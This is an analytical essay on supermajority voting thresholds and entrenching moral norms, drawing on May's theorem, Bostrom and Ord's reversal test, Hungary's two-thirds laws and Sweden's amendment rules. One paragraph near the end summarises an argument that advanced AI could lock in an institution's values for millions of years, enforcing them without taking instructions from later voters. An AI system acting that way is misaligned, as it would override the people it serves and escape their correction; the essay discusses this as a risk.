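Rappaport, McGinnis's co-author, replies in Law & Liberty that a 60 percent rule treats voters equally. Each voter has one vote, so the rule satisfies anonymity. He compares its bias against change to a rule that someone who tends to overeat adopts to make it harder for herself to decide to eat. He argues that democracy has to be justified by its results, and that a contestable, abstract idea of equality is not a good enough reason to use an inferior procedure.

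His distinction is sound but incomplete. Under a 60 percent rule, votes against change carry more weight, whoever casts them. But in some disputes people's circumstances decide which position they take. In a legislature of slaveholders and abolitionists, a high threshold for abolition gives the heavier votes to the slaveholders year after year. The comparison with dieting also overlooks that the overeater both benefits from her own rule and bears its burden, whereas when a community makes a norm hard to change, some people benefit and others bear the burden.

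Equality among voters also does not always lead to simple majority rule. Bartholdi, Hann‐Caruthers and colleagues (2021) show in *Equitable Voting Rules* that May's condition of anonymity is stricter than giving all voters identical roles, and that many other rules satisfy the weaker requirement. Suppose that nine voters live in three districts of three, each district decides by majority, and the option that wins most districts wins overall. Every voter has the same role, yet four voters, two in each of two districts, can defeat the other five. The paper also finds that as the population grows, the smallest group able to win under such equitable rules can shrink toward zero as a share of the population. The group can never be smaller than the square root of the population, which would be 1,000 people in a population of a million.

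May therefore proved that anyone who insists on all four conditions must accept simple majority rule for choices between two options, but not that a community ought to insist on neutrality. To object to a high threshold on a moral question, majoritarians need a further premise. They can claim that fairness to voters always requires neutrality between the options, which is hard to combine with Schwartzberg's exceptions for juries and basic rights. Or they can make the more modest claim that nobody has given a good enough reason for favoring this default. The second premise is easier to defend, but majoritarians have to defend it case by case.

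Przeworski lists three reasons someone might reject neutrality. A community may hold that certain rights deserve protection from majorities, that it knows the correct answer independently of what people want, or that some mistakes are worse than others. None of these reasons favors an option just because it is already in force. A rule could instead favor a particular outcome. Przeworski imagines one that would make abortion law stricter unless a two-thirds majority objected, whatever the current law. People with the opposite convictions could write a rule that made the law more permissive, with the same threshold for blocking it. Przeworski knows of no such rules in practice, and existing supermajority rules protect whatever is in force.

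A defender of Florida's threshold therefore cannot rely on rights alone. A rule meant to protect unborn life should not also protect a liberal abortion law once one has passed, and a rule meant to protect women's liberty should not have protected the six-week ban. Florida's threshold would have protected either law equally well, so it needs a justification that applies to existing norms in general, such as the value of stability.

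Such protection extends well beyond explicit thresholds. A legislature with two chambers can require more than a majority overall even if each chamber decides by simple majority. If each chamber has 50 seats and a bill has 36 supporters in one and 24 in the other, it fails in the second chamber, 24 to 26, despite the support of 60 of the 100 legislators. By Przeworski's formula, it would need the support of more than 62.5 percent of all legislators if its supporters kept dividing between the chambers in that proportion. He finds that at the end of the twentieth century, about 80 percent of the world's representative systems had either two chambers with power over legislation or someone outside the legislature, not counting courts, who could block or delay its bills. A majoritarian who applied May's conditions strictly would have to object to most of them.

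### Requiring 60 percent from both sides

A symmetrical supermajority rule answers Barry's complaint because it requires the same level of support for the existing norm as for the proposed one. But such a rule must sometimes declare a tie when the totals are unequal, since Goodin and List prove that no rule can at once give a minority a veto, treat both options alike, and avoid such ties.

A voting rule cannot give a minority a veto over new norms, treat adoption and rejection alike, and still reach a verdict whenever one side has more votes. Suppose any 41 of 100 voters can block a norm's adoption. If the rule treats both options alike, any 41 voters can also block its rejection. In a vote of 55 to 45, the 45 opponents can then prevent adoption and the 55 supporters can prevent rejection, so the group reaches no verdict.

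| Votes for and against | Simple majority | 60 percent to adopt | 60 percent for either option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65–35 | Adopted | Adopted | Adopted |
| 55–45 | Adopted | Default stands | No verdict |
| 50–50 | Tie | Default stands | No verdict |
| 45–55 | Rejected | Default stands | No verdict |
| 35–65 | Rejected | Default stands | Rejected |

With 100 voters, the symmetrical rule produces no decision when each side has between 41 and 59 votes. It also responds less to changes of mind. If 41 people support a norm and 59 oppose it, 19 opponents must change sides for it to pass. Goodin and List accept this, since any reason for demanding a larger majority is also a reason to give each vote less influence.

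The procedure must still specify what happens when neither side reaches 60. Letting the old norm stand would bring back the bias, and giving one member a casting vote would make the voters unequal. Leaving the matter open can also favor one side. Goodin and List recount that in Ukraine's 1994 parliamentary elections, a candidate needed the support of more than half of the registered voters. Low turnout left many seats empty, which helped the Communist Party and the old ruling elite, who did better elsewhere.

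They suggest handing the question to a separate procedure. In a federal system, the central government would act only if one side reached a supermajority, and otherwise each state or locality would decide for itself. Similarly, a national medical association could take no position on assisted dying and leave the matter to its regional branches. This works well only when the people affected can take part in the local decision. When the United States left slavery to its states, slaveholders made the local decision and enslaved people had no vote.

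Goodin and List also suggest that courts could draw out the implications of what large majorities have already accepted. Suppose a legislature votes on whether it is wrong to cause animals serious suffering for a small benefit, and on whether keeping pregnant sows in crates does this. If both propositions pass, a court could infer that using the crates is wrong. Goodin and List show that in an argument with three propositions, counting the conclusion, if more than two thirds of the legislature accept each of the first two, no majority of more than two thirds can reject the conclusion, provided that each member's views are consistent.

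That guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Suppose that in a legislature of 100 members, 67 accept the first proposition and 67 accept the second. At least 34 members must accept both, and therefore the conclusion. The other 66 may reject it, 33 because they deny the principle and 33 because they deny that it covers crates. The court could then ban crates against the wishes of almost two thirds of the legislature. Someone who wants a high threshold to keep a community from adopting norms it has not firmly accepted would hardly welcome this result.

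### Preferring a norm because it is already there

People may defend an existing norm only because they are used to it. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status-quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They describe a study of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with reliable service and one with much less reliable service. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable service, about 60 percent chose to keep it, and 5.7 percent chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with less reliable service, 58 percent kept what they had, and 5.8 percent chose the more reliable service.

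If voters are biased against new norms, a high threshold adds to an advantage the status quo already has. Suppose that 62 of 100 voters would support a norm on its merits, but five of them oppose it only because it is new. The norm gets 57 votes and fails under a 60 percent threshold. It would have passed under simple majority rule even with the bias, and it would have met the 60 percent threshold without the bias.

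Bostrom and Ord designed their test for judgments about human enhancement, but it applies to any norm that sets a level of something. Suppose a farming code gives each pregnant sow two square meters of floor, and a voter thinks that raising this to three would do more harm than good. The test is to ask her whether lowering it to one would also be worse. If she says yes, she believes that two square meters is better than the levels on either side of it. Few levels are, so she should be able to explain why this one is. She may have a good explanation, for example that a sow needs two square meters to turn around and gains little from a third. If she has none, Bostrom and Ord would suspect status-quo bias. A voter who would welcome the reduction to one square meter passes the test, though her view may still be wrong.

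The test is less useful for norms without such a scale. Same-sex couples either may marry or may not, and it isn't clear what moving the law in the opposite direction would mean. We can still ask whether a person's reasons would hold if the other norm were in force. In Florida, someone who thought it fair to require 60 percent of the vote to overturn the six-week ban could ask whether opponents of abortion should have needed 60 percent to overturn the earlier 24-week limit. If not, she values the ban more than the threshold. If so, she is consistent, but she still has to explain why existing norms in general deserve protection.

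One answer is that change is costly. Bostrom and Ord note that the United States might reasonably keep its customary units, even though the metric system is better, because switching would be so expensive. A new rule on sow housing means rebuilding barns and retraining inspectors. But the community pays these costs once, while the benefits continue. If new barns cost as much as ten years of benefits are worth, the benefits make up for the cost in ten years, provided that the community is willing to wait. Bostrom and Ord propose a second version of their test to help separate transition costs from bias. Suppose that farmers bred larger sows, and the code's space requirement rose from two square meters to three so that the animals could still turn around. Later the farmers return to smaller sows. If a voter would then keep the barns as they are, for the animals' sake and not merely to save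 the cost of another conversion, she thinks that three square meters is better for ordinary sows than two. Her original objection can only have been about the cost of the change.

Transition costs vary from one norm to another. Allowing same-sex couples to marry requires new forms at the registry office, while banning meat would put whole industries out of business. A single threshold of 60 percent treats both changes alike. Voters can also take these costs into account when they vote, so adding a threshold makes sense only if voters tend to underestimate them.

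A stronger defense is that a norm's survival is evidence in its favor. Old practices may solve problems that nobody remembers, and a clever critic may see a norm's burden without seeing what it prevents. The strength of this evidence depends on how often bad norms survive too. If 80 percent of good norms and 60 percent of bad ones last for a century, then someone who is 50 percent confident that a norm is good should become only 57 percent confident after learning that it has lasted that long. If just 10 percent of bad norms last a century, confidence should rise to 89 percent.

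Bostrom and Ord consider a biological version of this defense, that evolution would already have made any worthwhile improvement to human traits. They reply that the environment has changed, that old trade-offs may no longer apply, that the better trait may never have arisen, and that evolution selects for reproduction rather than well-being. A version of each reply applies to moral norms. The last is the most serious, since a norm can survive because powerful people enforce it. Slavery lasted for thousands of years, which shows mainly that slaveholders could maintain it. Survival is better evidence for a norm when the people who bear its burdens could have dropped it and did not. It is no evidence for a norm as new as Florida's six-week ban.

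In "Rescuing Conservatism," the philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people have reason to keep a valuable thing even if they could replace it with something somewhat more valuable. Someone who loves an old college would not demolish it just because an architect offered a somewhat better one. This challenges an assumption of the reversal test, which Bostrom and Ord use to assess consequences. A town that closes its shops on Sundays might sensibly refuse to move its day of rest to Wednesday because its people value the day they already have. They might refuse even if Wednesday would be slightly more convenient and the town would never have switched to Sunday had it started with Wednesday.

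Cohen's argument can justify some bias towards existing practices, but only if they are valuable, and other considerations can outweigh the reason to keep them. Cohen, a socialist, did not extend his conservatism to injustice. That limits the argument's use in moral disputes, where critics of a norm usually say it is unjust. If they are right, Cohen's argument does not protect the norm. A voter therefore has to decide whether the norm is unjust before she can tell whether the argument applies, whereas a 60 percent threshold protects the norm whether or not it is unjust.

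## Entrenching a moral norm against later majorities

Removing Florida's ban on confining pregnant pigs now requires a larger share of the vote than the ban won in 2002, because the state's 60 percent rule also applies to repeal. The rule therefore protects the ban, even though the rule's supporters had dismissed the ban as clutter.

Entrenchment can protect an old norm from a new one, or a new norm from later voters who regret it. The case for slowing down persuaders concerns only the old norm. Once a norm has passed, entrenchment works in favor of whoever got it passed, including a persuader who misled people. With full turnout, the fate of a norm that passes on a wave of enthusiasm depends on the two thresholds as follows:

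| Rule | Support needed to adopt the norm | Support needed later to survive a repeal vote |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority to adopt or repeal | more than 50 percent | 50 percent |
| 60 percent to adopt, simple majority to repeal | 60 percent | 50 percent |
| 60 percent to adopt or repeal | 60 percent | just over 40 percent |
| Simple majority to adopt, 60 percent to repeal | more than 50 percent | just over 40 percent |
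| Two thirds to adopt, no repeal | two thirds | none |

If repeal needs 60 percent of the vote, a persuader may have to win only once, even if voters later learn that the campaign's main claims were false. Someone who worries mainly about persuasion should therefore prefer the second rule in the table, which makes adoption hard and repeal easy, to the third, which Florida uses.

Under the second rule, a campaign can repeal a good norm with just over half of the votes on one day, but the norm's supporters then need 60 percent to bring it back. If the norm protects a group that others dislike, the group's members may reasonably want more security. But to justify making repeal hard, they need a reason to trust the voters who adopted the norm more than the voters who would repeal it.

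### Ulysses and the Sirens

The usual reason for entrenching a moral norm is that a community, like a person, can foresee its own weakness. The political theorist Jon Elster made the comparison famous in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any later order to release him. On this view, a constitution similarly keeps a people from acting on a weakness they foresaw.

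The story of Ulysses and the Sirens fits the worry about persuasion well, because the Sirens were persuaders. Ulysses knew beforehand how they would affect his judgment and that he would be wrong to give in. He also had to stay tied up only until the ship had passed them.

Stephen Holmes, another political theorist, defended self-binding in *Passions and Constraint* (1995) partly because it makes other decisions possible. The law professor Michael Gilbert, in *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse* (2017), quotes Holmes's point that a constitution prevents "the recurrent need to establish a basic framework for political life." A legislature that had to settle how to count votes before every vote would get little done. This is a good reason to entrench voting procedures and election dates, but a weaker reason to entrench a rule about who may marry, since a community can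 keep governing itself while it argues about marriage.

In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron rejected the comparison between entrenchment and Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. Someone who gives a friend her car keys before drinking knows that her judgment will soon be worse, and so does the friend. Disagreement about abortion doesn't come from impaired judgment in this way. Both sides have thought about the issue, they disagreed when the norm passed, and they will probably still disagree when someone proposes to repeal it.

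Waldron imagines a woman called Bridget who is torn between religious views. She settles on faith in a personal God, locks up her theology books and gives the keys to a friend, with instructions never to return them. Later her doubts come back and she asks for the keys. If the friend refuses, he is siding with one of her considered views against another, not protecting her from weakness of will.

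Waldron mainly objected to courts striking down laws in the name of rights, but much of his objection also applies to supermajority thresholds. Under a 60 percent rule for repeal, the minority that can block repeal has taken a side in the dispute, whereas the friend who holds the keys to Bridget's library in Waldron's example could be impartial.

Some collective weaknesses do resemble drunkenness. James Madison, a main drafter of the United States Constitution, worried about "sudden and violent passions", and a country that has just been attacked may be about to persecute someone. A community might also say in advance that it expects more skillful persuaders in the future and doesn't trust itself to resist them. Voters on either side can accept that reasoning, so Waldron's objection does not defeat it. But it supports entrenching a norm before a persuasive campaign begins, not straight after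 one, when the community has already been exposed to the persuasion.

Elster came to doubt that the model fits societies. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he credited the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip with the criticism that in politics people try to bind others, not themselves. The drafters of a constitution usually expect their opponents to win an election eventually, and entrenchment limits what those opponents can do. Elster also pointed out that people tend to write constitutions during crises, when they are least likely to be calm, so the drafters may be the ones whose judgment is impaired.

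### Binding people not yet born

Even if voters could bind themselves by entrenching a norm, it would also bind many later people who never voted on it. Thomas Jefferson put this objection to Madison in a letter of September 1789. He calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and law should lapse after that period unless the living renewed it.

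Jefferson anticipated the objection that each generation can repeal what it dislikes. He thought a power of repeal was no substitute for automatic expiry, because factions, bribery and unrepresentative assemblies keep majorities from getting their way. Under a 60 percent rule for repeal, a norm survives with the support of 41 percent of voters, while under Jefferson's scheme it would need a majority to renew it every 19 years.

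Madison answered in February 1790, warning of dangerous gaps between one constitution and the next. He thought that a government that kept expiring would lose the respect that comes with age. He added that the dead leave improvements as well as burdens, and that the living may owe something in return. He also argued that people tacitly consent to laws they don't repeal.

That last argument depends on how easy repeal is. If a bare majority can repeal a norm and never tries, that suggests it accepts the norm. But if repeal takes 60 percent, a 55 percent majority may oppose the norm and stay silent only because it knows it would lose. In a passage of *The Federalist* that Gilbert quotes, Madison praised the American amendment procedure for avoiding both "extreme facility" and an "extreme difficulty, which might perpetuate its discovered faults."

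How well expiry works depends on the norm. If a rule about sow housing lapsed while the legislature argued over its renewal, farmers could confine their animals for a few more months, but people could lose their freedom if a ban on slavery lapsed before the legislature acted.

### Why entrenched norms change in small steps

Jefferson and Madison disagreed about whether later generations could change what they inherit. Gilbert argues that entrenchment makes law harder to change and also limits how far any change that passes can depart from the old law.

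His model has seven voters, each with a preferred position on a scale. Each voter always chooses whichever of two options is nearer to that position. Suppose the voters are deciding how many hours a day farmers must let their pigs outdoors. The first voter prefers one hour, the second prefers two, and so on up to seven.

Under simple majority rule, four votes pass a change, and the law eventually moves to four hours, the middle voter's position. No proposal can beat it, since at most three voters want more and at most three want less. Under a rule requiring five votes, any law from three to five hours is stable. If the law is three hours, for instance, only four voters want more. Under a rule requiring six votes, any law from two to six hours is stable.

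Whoever writes the first law gains power as the threshold rises. An initial law of five hours would soon fall to four under simple majority rule, but it would stay at five hours under the five-vote rule, even though four of the seven voters want less. A persuader who can influence the first draft has more to gain from entrenchment than one who can only influence a later vote.

Now suppose the law requires one hour. Under simple majority rule, a proposal needs the vote of the person who wants four hours, and she prefers anything between one and seven hours to the existing law. Under the five-vote rule, it also needs the voter who wants three hours, and he will accept only something between one and five. Under the six-vote rule, it also needs the voter who wants two hours, who will accept only something between one and three. As the threshold rises, reformers need votes from people who are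 nearly content with the existing law, and those people will agree only to a small change.

Slow changes in opinion cause more trouble. Suppose the law requires three hours under the five-vote rule, and each voter's preferred requirement rises by 12 minutes a year. After a year, the third voter wants three hours and 12 minutes. The law can now rise, but only to less than three hours and 24 minutes, while the middle voter wants four hours and 12 minutes. As opinion keeps moving, the law changes in small steps and stays well short of what the middle voter wants. Gilbert calls this entrenchment failure, because the law is neither stable nor in line with opinion. But if opinion changes suddenly, even an entrenched law can catch up in a single step.

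Gilbert admits that good evidence is hard to find, because legislatures rarely vote on the more ambitious versions of a law that would have failed. He cites the Fifteenth Amendment, which forbade states to deny the vote on account of race. The Senate approved a draft that would also have protected the right to hold office, but the two chambers dropped that protection in negotiations. He also cites Texas, which amended its constitution in 2007, 2011, 2013 and 2015, each time extending a tax exemption for disabled veterans to a few more people.

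He also draws on a study of American ballots that put two conflicting proposals to voters at once. In 24 of 37 such pairs, the proposal closer to the existing law won more votes. Chance alone would produce 24 or more about one time in 20, so the result is suggestive but not strong. It supports the model's assumption that milder proposals tend to be more popular, but it doesn't show that higher thresholds made the resulting laws milder.

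The model's assumptions fit some moral norms better than others. Hours outdoors form a natural scale, but a community voting on whether to execute murderers has few intermediate positions to choose from. On such a question, a high threshold will more often block change altogether than reduce its size. People with strong moral views may also refuse to vote for a proposal that is closer to their ideal than the current rule. Someone who thinks killing animals for food is wrong might oppose slightly kinder farms because they make meat seem acceptable. If enough reformers vote that way, small changes will also fail.

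Gilbert also assumes that voters consider one issue at a time and don't trade votes. He thinks a constitutional convention can escape the problem because delegates can trade votes across issues. Those who want large changes on religious rights, for example, can offer something on education in return. He also sets aside courts, which can change what an entrenched norm means without amending it, as Florida's supreme court did with the right to privacy.

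Where the model fits, it partly supports high thresholds. Under a 60 percent rule, a persuader can get only a mild version of a bad norm adopted. But once a severe norm is in force, people who discover the mistake may be able to weaken the norm only a little at a time.

Places with similar amendment rules can also amend their constitutions at very different rates. Gilbert compares Alabama and Japan, which both required a majority of voters and a supermajority in each legislative chamber, set at 60 percent in Alabama and two thirds in Japan. Alabama amended its constitution about eight times a year, while Japan had not amended its constitution since adopting it after the Second World War. Gilbert suggests that Alabamans may have agreed with one another more than the Japanese did.

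In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015), Tom Ginsburg and James Melton compared the formal difficulty of amendment with how often constitutions were amended across many countries. They used the Comparative Constitutions Project, a database of the contents of national constitutions. They also tested the effect of "amendment culture", a country's shared attitudes to amending its constitution, which they measured by how often the country had amended its previous one. This measure predicted amendment better than the formal rules did.

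*Constitutional Rigidity Matters* (2022), by the political scientist George Tsebelis, disputes that conclusion. Tsebelis argues that strict rules prevent frequent amendment, whereas lenient rules merely permit it. Countries with lenient rules will then vary widely in how often they amend, so the overall correlation will look weak even if strict rules bind. The measure of culture is also a problem, because a country's past record may reflect its party system or another lasting feature as easily as its attitudes. Neither study singles out moral norms, so a defender of a 60 percent threshold can't infer from them how much moral change it would stop, and both give reason to doubt that the percentage alone could predict this.

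### Hungary's two-thirds laws

Elster's suspicion that drafters aim to bind their opponents fits Hungary closely. After the country became a democracy, certain laws on matters such as courts, elections and citizenship required a two-thirds vote in parliament, so that parties would have to compromise. Beáta Bakó recounts this history in *The Big Lie of Two Thirds Majority* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) and argues that the rule stopped producing compromise once a single party could win two thirds of the seats.

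Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won a two-thirds majority in parliament in 2010. Parliament passed a new constitution on April 18, 2011, according to *Continuity with Deficiencies*, a study of the document. It defined marriage as the union of a man and a woman. Fidesz also extended the two-thirds requirement to laws on pensions, asylum and some taxes, and now called the laws subject to it cardinal laws. In *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power*, Gizińska (2026) counts about 35 areas that the constitution assigned to such laws, including family policy. Bakó writes that in 2025 Fidesz used a cardinal law to let the justice minister suspend the citizenship of some dual nationals considered a threat to public order.

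European bodies objected early. The Venice Commission advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law. In *Hungary*, a notice about its opinion on the new constitution, it wrote that cultural, religious and moral policies "should not be cemented in a cardinal law". The Council's parliamentary assembly, PACE, thought the wide use of cardinal laws might be an attempt by the ruling majority to cement its own values and preferences.

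Fidesz also appointed people to long terms. Constitutional Court judges served 12 years, and the heads of the supreme court and the national judicial office served nine. A Budget Council that included Fidesz appointees could veto the budget, and the president could dissolve parliament if no budget had passed by the end of March. A new government with an ordinary majority would have had trouble changing taxes and might have had trouble staying in office.

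ConstitutionNet's *Out of Illiberal Christian Democracy* reports that Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 53 percent of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats in Hungary's April 2026 election. It needed 133 seats to amend the constitution, according to The Star's *Hungary's Tisza party seen winning two-thirds majority in parliament, Median projection shows* (2026). Fidesz had rewritten the electoral rules to favor the strongest party, which was now Tisza. If seats had matched votes, Tisza would have had about 105, enough to govern but 28 short of the number needed to amend. The other parties won 58 seats with 47 percent of the vote, nine too few to block an amendment. Because Hungary's threshold counts members of parliament rather than voters, 53 percent of the vote was enough to give Tisza the power to change the constitution, whereas 57 percent was not enough to change Florida's.

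Tisza used this majority quickly. In June, parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office and counted past service, which ruled out Orbán's return. RTVE's *Hungría aprueba una reforma constitucional para destituir al presidente Sulyok* (2026) reports that parliament passed a much larger amendment on July 13 by 139 votes to six, while Fidesz boycotted the session. The amendment ended President Tamás Sulyok's term, and he signed it within the week, according to Euronews' *Sulyok Tamás firma la reforma constitucional de Hungría* (2026). It also forced out several Constitutional Court judges by restoring an age limit of 70.

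The same amendment freed tax policy, public finances, state assets and farmland from the two-thirds requirement. Molnár (2026), in *Orbán meg akarta kötni a következő tíz kormány kezét*, reports that the government said cardinal laws needlessly restricted democratic majorities too small to amend the constitution. Elections, the presidency and the Constitutional Court stayed under cardinal laws. Tisza thus gave up part of its advantage, since a later Fidesz government with a bare majority could now rewrite the tax laws.

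Critics thought Tisza had nonetheless copied Fidesz's methods. Gizińska reports that the Hungarian Helsinki Committee and Human Rights Watch supported the aim of restoring the rule of law but warned that later majorities could use the same device to remove any official they disliked. The amendment also limited members of parliament to 12 years, counting past service, which will bar 22 of Fidesz's 52 members from running again. Fidesz told a Venice Commission delegation in October that the term limit restricts voters' choice (Ancsy 2026, *A Fidesz-frakció a Velencei Bizottság delegációjával találkozott Budapesten*).

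Magyar wants a new constitution that would be harder for later two-thirds majorities to amend, according to Fakti's *Péter Magyar launches process for a new constitution of Hungary*. Under a draft law published in December 2026, the government would write the text and a 40-member body would comment on it. Portfolio's *Nyilvános az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló társadalmi egyeztetés* (2026) reports that the governing party would name ten members and that the government plans a referendum to confirm the new constitution. Without the referendum, a party that won 53 percent of the vote would be entrenching its own choices more deeply than Fidesz did.

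### Protecting rights and protecting rulers

Levitsky and Ziblatt (2025), in *When Should the Majority Rule?*, offer a way to tell acceptable entrenchment from the kind Fidesz practiced. They would protect individual liberties, such as free speech and equality before the law, from majorities. They would also protect the democratic process, so that a government can't use a temporary majority to change the rules and stay in power. They would leave elections and ordinary legislation to majorities. They point out that limits on majorities often protect powerful people, because outgoing rulers help write those limits. Augusto Pinochet's government in Chile, for example, gave itself nine appointed senators, who later denied the elected center-left coalition control of the Senate.

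By this standard, Hungary had good reason to entrench its electoral law but none to entrench its pension rules, which is roughly the distinction Tisza made in July. But a two-thirds rule also allowed Fidesz to rewrite the electoral law. A threshold protects the democratic process only from those who cannot reach it. Levitsky and Ziblatt recommend requiring two thirds in a legislature with two chambers, or approval by two successive parliaments. Hungary's parliament has one chamber, and each of five consecutive elections gave a single party two thirds of the seats.

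The distinction is less helpful for moral norms. Levitsky and Ziblatt count bodily autonomy and the choice of a marriage partner among the liberties that most Western democracies now protect from majorities. An opponent of abortion would reply that the fetus's right to life deserves the same protection. Both sides can then claim to be protecting rights, which brings back Waldron's problem. Unless animals have rights too, Levitsky and Ziblatt's argument would leave a rule on sow housing to ordinary majorities, because it restricts nobody's vote and protects no person's liberty.

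Hungary's voters could undo much of Fidesz's work after 16 years because they could still vote the party out. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could make entrenchment last for millions of years or more. Human institutions drift because their members die, their successors read the rules differently, and officials sometimes disobey. AI systems could store an exact record of an institution's values, correct copying errors, and enforce those values without relying on human officials. The argument assumes that people can build AI that can do the work of human experts and reliably pursues the goals they set. It also assumes that one institution, or a group acting together, becomes too powerful for any rival to overthrow. A 60 percent rule for repeal is a much weaker form of entrenchment, because voters can still overturn the norm if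 enough of them change their minds. If AI systems enforced a norm and took no instructions from later voters, a mistaken norm adopted through persuasion could remain in force after everyone who adopted it had died, even if all their descendants wanted it repealed.

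## Delay and repeated votes as an alternative to high thresholds

A community that fears being rushed into a new moral norm could require the norm to win a majority vote twice, a year apart. The norm would fail if a campaign's effect wore off before the second vote, but a minority could not block a norm that most people still wanted.

Schwartzberg favors procedures of this kind. She doesn't want a snap referendum or a swift legislative vote to settle fundamental questions, arguing that people's judgments need deliberation and time to develop. She recommends "complex-majoritarian institutions" to help them develop. In an interview with Bullock and Long, *Counting the Many Interview with Melissa Schwartzberg*, she mentions delays, successive majority votes, and rules that require several kinds of majority at once, such as a majority of the population, of the states and of both houses of Congress.

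### Stability, consensus and minorities

Schwartzberg writes that people usually defend supermajority rules as a way to keep institutions stable, build consensus and protect vulnerable minorities. Delay helps most with stability. If adoption and repeal both take two votes a year apart, a farmer about to rebuild his barns gets at least a year's notice of any change, and a small shift in opinion is less likely to undo the norm. But Schwartzberg thinks people worry too much about instability. She told Bullock and Long that major laws are now so hard to pass in the United States that the stakes of each one seem extremely high, and that making decisions easier to revisit would lower the stakes. Long delays make decisions harder to revisit, so her argument is also a reason to keep delays short.

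Delay does less to build consensus. A 58 percent majority that expects to keep its supporters can ignore everyone else for the whole year, while a 51 percent majority has more reason to make concessions because it could easily lose the second vote.

Requiring several kinds of majority makes reformers look for support in more places, but it can bring back the minority veto. Suppose a federation has ten states, the five smallest contain 20 percent of the voters, and a new norm needs a majority of the states. Narrow majorities in those five states, together just over 10 percent of all voters, can block it. Under a 60 percent rule, opponents would need about four times as many votes. This part of Schwartzberg's proposal is therefore open to her own objection to supermajority rules.

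To protect minorities, she would give specific groups a veto over a few decisions that affect their basic interests, such as those about an Indigenous group's water rights. A 60 percent rule lets a wealthy minority with 41 percent of the vote block any proposal, but doesn't let a group with 5 percent block one by itself. A targeted veto avoids both problems if the community can agree on who needs one. In a dispute over abortion, for example, opponents would want a veto on behalf of the fetus, and supporters would want one for women who may become pregnant.

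### Four ways to slow a majority down

| Procedure | Who can block a new norm | For how long | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two majority votes a year apart | Half of those voting, on either occasion | Until supporters win two votes in a row | The campaign lasts the year, or resumes before the second vote |
| Two majority votes in a legislature, with an election between them | Half of the legislators voting, before or after the election | At least until the next election | Voters choose their representatives because of other issues |
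| Absolute majority (more than half of all members) | Half of the members, counting those who stay away | Until enough supporters turn up | Members defeat the norm without openly opposing it |
| Falling threshold: two thirds, then 60 percent, then a majority, a year apart | Just over a third, then just over 40 percent, then half | Two years, if a majority still supports the norm | A large burst of enthusiasm carries the first vote |

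Requiring two majority votes still favors the default, because supporters of a change have to win twice and opponents only once. A persuader who wants to keep the old norm can therefore concentrate all their effort on one vote. If a proposal has a 70 percent chance of winning each vote, and the first result doesn't affect the second, its chance of winning both is 49 percent. But opponents need half of the votes on at least one occasion to block the change, whereas under a 60 percent rule they need only about 40 percent.

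An absolute majority rule stops a small group from taking advantage of its colleagues' absence, though it doesn't cause delay by itself. In Vermeule's example, 51 members of a 100-member body must attend, so 26 could pass a measure under ordinary majority rule, whereas an absolute majority rule always requires 51 votes. The absolute rule also lets members help defeat a measure by abstaining, without admitting that they oppose it. Vermeule thinks this secrecy can help legislators resist pressure from an interest group. The secrecy also means that an old norm can survive without many people having to defend it in public.

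Under a falling threshold, a minority can delay a norm but can't block it forever. *Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende*, a 2025 report by the Swedish parliament's constitution committee (Konstitutionsutskottet), describes a similar rule for the main provisions of the Riksdag Act, which ranks between Sweden's constitution and its ordinary laws. Parliament can change these provisions at once if three quarters of those voting and more than half of all members agree. Otherwise it can pass the change by simple majority twice, with an election in between. Just over a quarter of those voting can therefore delay a change until after an election, but can't block it after that.

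### Steady support and fading support

Suppose 56 percent of a community steadily supports one proposed norm. A second proposal has 62 percent support just after a vivid campaign but 48 percent a year later.

| Support for the norm | One vote with a 60 percent threshold | Two majority votes a year apart |
|---|---|---|
| 56 percent in both years | Fails | Passes after a year |
| 62 percent, then 48 percent | Passes at once | Fails at the second vote |

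Under the 60 percent rule, the community rejects the norm that most people keep wanting and adopts the one most people soon oppose.

Other numbers would make the 60 percent rule look better. If support for the second proposal fell only to 52 percent, it would pass under both rules. Even with the original numbers, the 60 percent rule would have stopped that proposal if the community had voted a year later. And if support for a norm grew from 48 to 62 percent, the community could adopt it in the second year under the 60 percent rule, but not until the third under the two-vote rule.

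### How Sweden amends its constitution

Sweden has long relied on delay to protect its constitution. Under the rules in the committee's report, parliament (the Riksdag) must pass the same text twice, by a majority of those voting each time, with an election between the two votes. Parliament must receive the proposal at least nine months before the election, unless five sixths of the constitution committee agree to an exception. A third of the members can also force a binding referendum on election day. Nobody had used that power, according to Ruotsi's *Defending Democracy* (2023).

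The length of the delay depends on when the first vote takes place. Karpmyr (2026), in *Riksdagen ger grönt ljus till flera grundlagsändringar*, reports that on November 4, 2026, the Riksdag gave final approval to amendments it had first passed in June 2023, May 2024 and October 2025. The delay was more than three years for the earliest amendments and about 13 months for the latest.

A week later, the Riksdag made abortion a constitutional right. It had first voted for this on May 20, less than six months earlier, according to the Riksdag's *Yes to constitutional amendments on abortion, citizenship and freedom of association* (2026). Whoever controls the parliamentary timetable can shorten the wait between votes by holding the first one close to an election. A new rule will normally require the first vote to take place at least four months before election day. Under that rule, the May 20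 vote would have been a week too late for the September 13 election.

The abortion amendment belonged to a package that also allowed laws to revoke some dual nationals' citizenship and to restrict criminal associations. The package passed by 292 votes to 51, according to Gulf News' *Sweden amends constitution to allow revoking citizenship of dual nationals*. Edlund, in *Rödgrön splittring om återkallande av medborgarskap*, reports that the Left Party and the Greens largely supported the right to abortion but voted against the package because of its other changes.

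Ruotsi (2025) explains in *Political Consensus in the Balance* that the second parliament has to accept or reject a package as a whole, because both votes must be on the same text. Legislators who discover a flaw during the delay can't correct it without starting again. Voters have even less chance to separate the issues, because at the election they can only choose among parties that also have positions on many other subjects.

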